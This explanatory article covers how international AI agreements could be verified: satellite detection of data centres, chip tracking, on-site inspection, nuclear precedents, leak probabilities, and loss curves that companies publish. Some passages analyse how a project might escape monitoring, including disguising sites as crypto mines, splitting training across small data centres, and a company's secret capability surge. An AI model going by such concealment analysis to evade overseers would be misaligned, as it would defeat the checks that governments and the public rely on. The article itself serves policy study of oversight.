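*How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals, including four of the five above, and found that six include satellite monitoring and seven include on-site inspectors. The proposals differ mainly on how far satellite images can be relied on as evidence.

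Several proposals favor tracking AI chips because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. An inspector could count chips at the factory and follow them to their destination. In principle, this works equally well for a building of any size, whereas satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s.

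Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres, has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further work will trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips would be enough for one of the biggest AI sites in the world.

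Inspections and declarations help in a different way, by making each suspicious building a better lead. Suppose the world has 1,000 large data centres and one of them is secretly breaking an agreement. (These numbers are invented, though a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325.) Even if a satellite search finds all 1,000, each has only a 0.1% chance of being the offender. If governments must declare their sites and 980 appear on the list, the offender is among the other 20, assuming its owner has not declared it. Each of those 20 has a 5% chance, and inspectors could visit them all.

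The Federation of American Scientists likewise treats satellite images as a complement to other sources. Its study found them good for following the construction of data centres, but poor for finding unknown ones or monitoring them once they are running.

All of these plans need political consent, and many need equipment that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a slightly more optimistic assessment of the near term, because inspectors counting chips on site can often replace technology that is not ready.

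### The nuclear record

Nuclear agreements are the closest thing to a track record. American and Soviet treaties from the 1970s onwards let each side watch the other with its own satellites and forbade interference. This worked fairly well for missile silos and submarines, which are large and few in number. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also needed on-site inspectors, and Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making that treaty possible.

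Finding secret programmes proved harder. Until the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, mainly checked the material that governments declared. During that time Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's members agreed a stronger system with wider access. The IAEA now also searches the scientific literature and uses satellite images to check what states report and plan inspections.

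Even after these changes, tips from people often came before satellite images. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly named a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and commercial satellite images of it appeared in the press that December. The IAEA and the public learned of Syria's secret reactor only after Israel bombed it in September 2007. In a disastrous false alarm, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 because they believed it still had banned weapons, although inspectors working there had found no stockpiles.

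An AI project would be harder to find than a nuclear one in some respects. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. A nuclear programme, by contrast, needs uranium and either enrichment plants or reactors. But the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of uranium, so inspectors under an agreement that tracked chips from the factory could have an advantage that early nuclear inspectors lacked.

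A right to inspect also does little good if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

### Could anyone hide a large project?

The argument that a big AI project would be discovered rests on its size. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws at least 100 megawatts, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal. Builders, suppliers, power companies and investors would all know something. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the leading models, few enough that intelligence agencies would notice if many disappeared from view.

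A simple calculation shows why the number of insiders matters. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.999^N

With 3,000 people the chance of a leak is 95%, but with 100 people it is about 10%. These figures assume that people leak independently of one another, which tends to overstate the chance because an employer can choose loyal staff and a government can threaten them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed well over 100,000 people, and the public learned its purpose only when the first bomb fell on Japan, though Soviet spies knew much earlier. A rival government might therefore learn of a similar AI project long before any newspaper reported it.

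The physicist Georgy Flyorov had also guessed at the American bomb work from open sources. In 1942 he noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin about it. A similar halt in publication would reveal less about AI, since the leading companies already keep most of their methods secret.

Public monitoring could fail even if nobody can hide a huge building, because observers might misjudge its purpose. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, and the one at Rockdale closely resembles an AI site. A single project can also use several data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over distant sites will lose little efficiency, so they want rules that cover small data centres as well as large ones.

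The two camps agree on more than they seem to. Satellites would probably reveal a new site with 100,000 H100s, but they could not show that a known site had begun work forbidden by a treaty. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers, because Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, so a project would need fewer human researchers.

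### When less computing is enough

Most of these proposals assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published evidence against a simple version of that assumption on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms had produced most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

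Running at peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would need:

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.1 million seconds ≈ 58 days

Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at 40% of peak the run would take about five months. A data centre near the limit of detection could therefore do as much computing as it took to train most of this year's Claude models, if its owner had methods as good as Anthropic's.

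Four of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit training runs above a fixed size. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the two lower limits. The other two proposals would allow it, but only with a licence.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's claim covers most of its models, so the largest may well have used more. Kaplan also still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company spends a lot of it on experiments that never become products, and the total for one finished model leaves those out.

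Many algorithms also work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A group with few chips would gain much less from such a method, whether stolen or published.

Monitoring big data centres is a reasonable way to find out who could lead the field, but a poor way to rule out a smaller group following a few years behind, and it will get worse at this as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year (a rate invented for illustration), a model that takes a 100-megawatt site today would take 11 megawatts in two years and under 4 in three. Any agreement that relied on satellites would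 have to be in place, with existing chips registered, before the sites needed became that small.

### Signals that companies choose to publish

For a sudden gain inside a known company, the best public evidence so far came from the company itself. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

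loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026.

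This warning came nine months after the change began. Satellite images and truck movements could not have replaced it, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they have neither the code nor the unreleased models. OpenAI could also stop publishing the figures. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the decision to publish them took some thought because they help competitors see where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

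People also disagree about what the break means. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the timing fits what was already public. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its founders described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, the jump came mostly from a backlog of research and does not show that AI had begun to speed up its own development. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is proven.

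A public that monitored only loss could also miss a gain in ability altogether. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

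Kaplan's reply to OpenAI included Anthropic's own figures. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the charts showed three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, a gap outsiders could not measure until Anthropic published the charts.

Independent testers can detect improvements in AI models without a company's figures, but usually only in models they can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR and found that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Scher suggests testing models for unexplained improvements to check compliance with a treaty, but notes that this fails if the developers keep the model entirely secret.

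A company could pull far ahead without the public knowing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers a case in which AI speeds up a company's research so much that the AI's abilities surge within months. The essay calls a secret surge "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Leaks, energy use and the need to raise money all make secrecy harder. But a company would build most of its data centres before the surge began, and data centres that serve customers look much like those that run AI researchers. Even an employee who spoke out might fail to convince anyone, because the claim would sound like the usual hype. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or records of the model at work.

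Anthropic has proposed to publish more, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their findings would be much better evidence than a chart on a website, although Anthropic would still be choosing to admit them. Outsiders could use satellite estimates of the data centres Anthropic uses, which are usually right to within a factor of 1.4, to test whether its total for computing power is plausible, but only someone inside could check how the company divides it.
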